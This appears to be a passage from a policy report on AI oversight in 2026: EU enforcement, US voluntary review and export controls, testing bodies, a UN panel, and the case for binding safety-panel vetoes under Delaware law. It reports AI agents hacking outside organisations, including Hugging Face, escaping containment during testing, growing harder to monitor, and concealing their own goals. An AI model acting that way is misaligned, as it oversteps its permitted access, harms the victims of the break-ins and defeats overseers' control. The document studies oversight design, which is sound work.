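### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

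By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. These rules apply to developers who place a model on the EU market, as the Future of Life Institute explains, and a model in testing may not be on any market. But the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce risks that stem from development as well as from sale and use. If the Act does not cover models in testing, an alert about an unreleased model might not lead to any action.

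The panel held a special meeting on the incidents on October 9. It has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

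The Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions no qualified alert. That is weak evidence that the panel has sent none, because the regulation lets the Commission keep some of the panel's advice confidential and doesn't make clear whether the Commission must publish alerts. The panel also had little reason to send one about these incidents, since the AI Office was already investigating and was using the panel's questions. An alert would matter more if the office were reluctant to investigate a model.

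Critics want the Commission to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter from The Future Society and other groups that urges it to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Critics also worry that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Talks are a sensible way to improve a company's paperwork, but they are harder to defend as the main response to a model that has already broken into another company's systems. Still, four months is not long for an investigation of this kind.

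### The American voluntary framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to cooperate with the government but did not require them to. The government would develop classified tests of how well models can attack computers, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury. Officials had until August 1 to design a framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*).

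The administration says its review of AI models is not a licensing system. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order as stating that "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. On paper, a developer can refuse to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the government thinks of it.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the order. Senator Bernie Sanders objected that it "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to the law firm King & Spalding. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq argued that taking part might become nearly mandatory, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract national security scrutiny. Both can be partly right, because the order compels nobody, but its disclaimer covers only the section that sets up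 the framework and does not limit the government's other powers.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. On June 12 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said the government was concerned about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls.

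The letter restricted exports and did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans. But the company disabled the models for everyone the same day, presumably because it couldn't reliably identify foreign users.

The department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

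Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). He may well be right about the law. Speed also matters when officials believe people can misuse a model already on sale. But no panel had given public advice on the models, and the government had not published its letter, so outsiders could not check whether the danger justified the order. The Commission would have needed evidence that the developer had broken the AI Act to take a similar emergency measure.

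### Can the review stay voluntary?

Officials had not yet designed the new framework when Commerce acted, so the action did not enforce a verdict from it. But the action showed every other developer what the government could do. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI at first did so. OpenAI might have agreed with the government about the risk, but it had also just seen a competitor lose two models, and a company in that position may feel it has to comply with a request.

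A small increase in the risk of an export order can be enough to make a developer accept a review, even if the government never threatens one. In a hypothetical case, a 30-day review would cost the developer $20 million in delayed sales, and an export order would cost it $400 million. The developer should accept the review if refusing would raise the chance of an order by more than 5 percentage points.

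The same power could also discourage companies from taking part, because a developer that hands over a model may give officials the evidence they need to restrict it. Aghion and Tirole argue that people share less with a superior who can overrule them. Similarly, a worried developer might cooperate formally while volunteering as little as possible. The government could reduce this fear by stating publicly which kinds of findings would lead to an export order, even if it kept the tests secret.

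The review is advisory in law, but whether a developer can refuse its advice in practice depends on the Commerce Department. Europe had a similar but milder situation. The European Commission confirmed on June 1 that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to Mythos, according to PPC Land. The agreement was voluntary, but Anthropic made it knowing that the Commission would be able to demand access two months later.

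### What the testing institutes can do

The British government founded its testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. It gave the institute no legal power to demand a model or block its release, and said at the time that the institute would not certify models as safe. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of the agencies that the June order assigned to work on the voluntary framework (Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026)). Both bodies have relied on agreements with developers to test models before release.

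Once a developer has published a model's weights, government testers can evaluate the model without the developer's agreement. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, without needing its consent. The centre warned users about the models but did not stop anyone from using them.

Published findings often come too late to affect a release. In 2024 the two institutes tested an Anthropic model before its release and published their joint results about four weeks after the release. The British institute's September 2026 report on unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra appeared more than three weeks after OpenAI released that model. A developer can act sooner on results it receives privately, but the public then has to trust that it did.

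| Body | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it publish findings? | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | No, it must ask the AI Office | Yes, except confidential material | No |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, except confidential material | Yes, on the EU market |
| US and UK testing institutes | No, before release they rely on agreements | Yes, within those agreements | No |
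| US Commerce Department | Not under the June order | Yes, but it kept its June letter private | Yes, in effect, through export licences |
| UN scientific panel | No | Yes | No |

The American centre and the export-control officials work in the same department, so a worrying test result can reach someone with the power to act on it even if the centre issues no formal alert. It is unclear whether the centre's tests contributed to the June letter. The British institute has no such officials in its department, and its influence depends more on publishing. It also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by outside experts.

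### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to inform governments. Its 40 members come from every region, and its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The founding resolution calls for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The panel gives no verdict on whether a company may release a model, so decision-makers have nothing to override.

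The panel has still examined one company's conduct closely. On September 21, 2026, it published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The panel found that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

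Two days later, in a speech to the UN Security Council, Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing would give somebody a veto, which goes well beyond the panel's task of describing the evidence. Keeping licensing separate from the panel's work probably helps the panel, because governments that oppose licensing can still accept its account of what happened.

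The panel's reports also reach countries without their own AI testers. But a General Assembly resolution cannot compel a company to hand over documents, and OpenAI has no duty to answer the brief. Bengio also sits on the EU panel. If he and 30 colleagues there issued a qualified alert with similar evidence about a particular model, the AI Office would have two weeks to decide how to respond.

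## Which decisions warrant a binding verdict

A panel that can stop releases will sometimes stop safe ones. If the chief executive can overrule the panel, dangerous releases will sometimes go ahead. Whether the panel's verdict should be binding depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose a company proposes 1,000 releases, of which 50 are unsafe. Its panel flags 80 percent of the unsafe models and 10 percent of the safe ones, giving 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones. It misses the other 10 unsafe models. Let H be the harm from releasing an unsafe model and D the loss from stopping a safe one.

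| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models stopped | Expected loss per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No panel | 50 | 0 | 0.05H |
| Company follows half of all warnings, at random | 30 | 47.5 | 0.03H + 0.0475D |
| Company follows 90% of correct warnings and 20% of false ones | 14 | 19 | 0.014H + 0.019D |
| Verdict binds | 10 | 95 | 0.01H + 0.095D |

Once H exceeds about 2.4D, a binding verdict beats both having no panel and following half the warnings at random. The threshold is the same for both because following half the warnings at random is an even mixture of a binding verdict and no panel. A company whose overrides have nothing to do with whether a warning is right therefore gains nothing from its discretion. It should follow all the warnings if they are worth following and none otherwise.

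For the company that aims its overrides well, a binding verdict is better only if H exceeds about 19D. That company overrides 80 percent of false warnings and 10 percent of correct ones, so it is eight times as likely to override a false warning as a correct one. The threshold is therefore eight times 2.4, or about 19. By the same calculation, a company that overrides 50 percent of false warnings and 40 percent of correct ones does better under a binding panel once H exceeds about 3D.

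A company usually needs information the panel lacked to judge well which verdicts to override. The FDA often approved drugs after a negative vote once newer data had arrived, and an AI company could run more tests after a warning. But a chief executive who overrides the panel on the same evidence because a competitor launches next week is probably no better than chance at picking out the mistaken warnings. The executive could do worse than chance if the most capable models are both the most dangerous and the most profitable, because the company would then be most eager to override the correct warnings.

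The company also bears most of D but perhaps only a small part of H. If it expected to bear a tenth of H, it would want to ignore the panel's warnings until H reached about 24D, although society would gain from following them once H exceeded 2.4D.

H is the average harm from an unsafe release, and most unsafe releases will not end in disaster. If an unsafe release had a 1 percent chance of causing $300 billion in damage, enough to count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, H would be $3 billion. If D, the cost of wrongly holding back a safe model, were $100 million, H would be 30 times D, and a binding verdict would be better than allowing even the well-aimed overrides. In a dispute over whether a chatbot is too blunt with its users, H might be smaller than D, and the company should be free to ignore the panel.

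### Objections to a binding panel

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier argue that a board with binding powers would probably be more effective than an advisory one and a more credible commitment to safety. They do not recommend one for every company, because they think the right design depends heavily on context, and they expect many companies to refuse to give up the power. That reluctance explains why binding boards are rare, but it does not make them a bad idea. Better objections concern how a board would use its power.

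The risk that a panel will be too slow is mostly an argument against having a review at all, since an advisory panel needs as long to study a model as a binding one does. Either kind may be slow to meet. The Oversight Board's rules call for eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting, though only two days for a remote one, and Axon's ethics board had just two official meetings a year. A binding refusal adds delay only afterwards, while the company fixes the problem and returns for a second review, and a deadline for that review would limit the delay. A panel that can only stop releases also cannot slow down a company that wants to switch a model off.

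The panel may also know too little, because a company can leave out bad results or bury them in long documents. If the panel in the example caught only 40 percent of unsafe models and gave as many false warnings as before, its binding verdict would beat having no panel only above 4.75D, twice the earlier figure. The stakes must therefore be higher to justify giving a badly informed panel a veto. However, a panel with a veto can refuse to clear a model until it sees the raw results, while an advisory panel can only complain. The panel with a veto should also have a right to the evidence, since a company may share less with a panel that can overrule it.

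Some people worry that a binding panel makes it less clear who is responsible. If a model that the panel cleared causes serious damage, the chief executive can blame the panel. *How to design an AI ethics board* adds that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board to do it.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue the reverse about military uses of AI. When nobody has the authority to refuse, researchers, universities and funders can all deny that they were in control, and a written ethics review can substitute for changing the decision. In their small mathematical model, with six parties in a chain and default settings, only about 13 percent of responsibility is enforceable without a veto, compared with 100 percent with one. But they assumed the 100 percent figure, so the model illustrates their argument without supporting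 it.

Advice can blur responsibility too. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on an expert the company chose with reasonable care. Directors who release a model on an advisory panel's recommendation can already point to that panel. A one-way veto, like that of a research ethics board, keeps responsibility fairly clear. The panel answers for what it blocks and clears, and the company still answers for every release because nobody ordered it to go ahead.

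Giving a panel binding power also gives companies more reason to capture it, as Sahoo and colleagues concede. If the company under review captures the panel and it clears everything, the public is no better protected than it would be without a panel, but people may feel safer than they are. If a competitor captures it, the panel can block good models, so the company needs a way to appeal. Sahoo and colleagues want vetoes to apply only above thresholds set in advance, with group decisions, appeals and protection from retaliation. They would also give people at risk from a system, such as communities under surveillance, as much say as the technical experts. That would make it harder for one profession to dominate the panel, but someone would have to choose who speaks for those communities.

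*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between reviewing companies and working for them. These safeguards would also suit panel members. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest that a central "meta oversight board" could supervise the boards of several companies. It could hear appeals, but it would be an even more attractive target for capture.

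The most worrying objection to binding verdicts is that panel members might grow timid if a refusal ended a project. If a binding verdict led the panel to flag only 60 percent of unsafe models and 4 percent of safe ones, the expected loss would be 0.02H + 0.038D, which is higher than under the well-aimed overrides whatever H and D are. The company would release 20 unsafe models instead of 14. AI panels do not yet have a long enough record for anyone to measure this effect. It should be smaller if a refusal means "not until you fix this", because members would not feel they were ending years of work.

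### What company law allows

*How to design an AI ethics board* warns that the law may limit how much power a company can transfer to a panel. In Delaware, where OpenAI's business and many other large American companies are legally based, the board of directors manages the company unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The board can give its powers to a committee, but only directors can sit on it, so a panel of outside scientists cannot be such a committee unless its members join the board.

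A contract can also make too many decisions subject to a binding veto. In 2014, the day before its shares began trading, the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed that its board would need the founder's written consent for 18 kinds of action, including the annual budget and the choice of senior officers. Laster (2024) held in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, that these rights together left the directors with almost nothing to decide for themselves. Laster quoted a law professor's line, "the power to review is the power to decide," in answer to the bank's argument that the founder had only vetoes.

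A safety panel's veto might still be lawful under that reasoning. Laster left open whether a smaller set of rights would be lawful, and a veto over dangerous releases would leave directors free to set budgets, raise money and dismiss the chief executive. He also accepted that ordinary business contracts routinely restrict directors, as when a lender forbids dividends. But a safety panel's veto looks more like a rule for governing the company than a loan condition, and releasing models is a large part of what an AI company does.

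Delaware's legislature responded to the ruling within months. Since August 2024, the Delaware Code has let a company promise its current or future stockholders to get the approval of "1 or more persons or bodies" before it takes specified actions. The wording seems broad enough to include an outside panel. In January 2026, the state's Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision, but only because the stockholder had sued almost nine years after the agreement. As Stark (2026) explains in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance Case*, the court did not decide whether the founder's rights had broken the law.

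A company can therefore make its panel's verdicts binding, but it has to choose the right document. The safest is the charter, which directors normally cannot amend without a stockholder vote. Laster noted that a company could attach most of the Moelis founder's rights to a single "golden share", whose terms become part of the charter. Anthropic's Trust already holds one special share for electing directors, and a panel could hold a share that carries a veto over releases.

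A contract with a stockholder is easier to arrange but easier to undo, because the company and the stockholder can usually agree to cancel it. If that stockholder is the founder, the panel's power lasts only as long as the founder wants it to. A contract with a panel that owns no shares is the least certain choice, since the 2024 law covers only agreements with stockholders.

The founders of Goosehead Insurance had rights much like those at Moelis. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Laster (2026) approved a settlement that lets the board act without the founders' approval if it reasonably decides that its legal duties to the company and its stockholders require this. The board must normally first give notice and a hearing to the founders, who can challenge its decision in court.

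An AI company could copy the clause by giving its panel the founders' role. How much the panel could stop would then depend on the directors' duties. At an ordinary company, directors might argue that their duty to stockholders requires them to release a profitable model. OpenAI's directors would find that harder to argue, because they must consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security.

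### Between advice and a veto

A company can also let a panel stop a release for a limited time. In the running example, suppose any warning stops a model for 30 days, and the delay loses a tenth of D if the model is safe. During the 30 days, further tests confirm three-quarters of the correct warnings. The company withholds those models and releases all others. The expected loss is then 0.02H + 0.0095D, and a permanent veto is better only if H exceeds about 8.6D.

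The 30-day stop helps only if the company uses the time to run tests. If it just waits, it releases the same unsafe models a month later. So the power to stop a release should come with a list of the tests that would settle the question and the right to see the results. A temporary stop is useful when a few weeks of work can answer the question, such as whether a safeguard survives a new kind of attack. It does little to resolve doubts about how a model will behave after a year of use.

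A company could also let its directors override the panel, but only by a large majority. Delaware allows a company to require such a majority in its charter or bylaws. The charter is again safer, because directors who can amend the bylaws might remove the requirement before they vote on the release.

Requiring a larger majority makes overrides rarer and can also make them more likely to fall on false warnings. Suppose nine directors judge each case independently, and each has a 70 percent chance of voting to override a false warning and a 40 percent chance of voting to override a correct one. Under a simple majority, they would override 90 percent of false warnings and 27 percent of correct ones. If they needed seven votes, they would override 46 percent of false warnings but less than 3 percent of correct ones. The stricter rule blocks many more safe models, so it is worth having only if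 H exceeds about 4.3D. Its benefit also depends on the directors' independence. If all nine vote as the chief executive wishes, seven votes are no harder to get than five.

A third choice is what happens if the panel gives no verdict. *How to design an AI ethics board* notes that a high quorum or voting threshold can bias a board towards inaction. The panel's rules determine whether inaction blocks a model or allows it to proceed.

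If the panel's silence is unrelated to whether a model is safe, the model's chance of being unsafe is still 5 percent, and holding it back is worthwhile only if H exceeds 19D. But the panel may be silent because the company has not handed over the evidence. For high-stakes models, silence should therefore block the release, so that the company gains nothing by being slow to answer questions. To stop the panel from blocking a model by never deciding, an overdue case could pass to an appeal body instead of ending in automatic release.

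Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a strict version for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. At formal checkpoints, staff would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts the authority to approve or reject key decisions, especially on training new models and giving systems more permissions. Staff would have to report dangerous capabilities well before those capabilities reached the level that required a pause. An AI company could use the same two levels, with advice at the lower and a binding stop at the higher.

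Finally, a company could make verdicts binding only on steps it cannot take back, such as publishing a model's weights. Suppose an unsafe model would do 60D of harm if the company published the weights, but only 5D if it hosted the model itself and switched it off after a month. A binding verdict is then better than the well-aimed overrides for publishing the weights, but worse for the hosted release.

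The distinction also matters when comparing companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI and Naver the same score for board oversight, 90 percent, although Naver's board or its risk committee makes the final decision, while OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse a decision. A quick reversal may be nearly as good as having the board or committee decide first if the model is hosted, but it comes too late if the weights have been published.

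A list of irreversible steps should include more than publishing weights. A hosted model that helps someone make a pathogen can do permanent harm before the company switches it off. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. The list should therefore include giving internet access to a model that can break into computer systems, even if only the company's own engineers use it.
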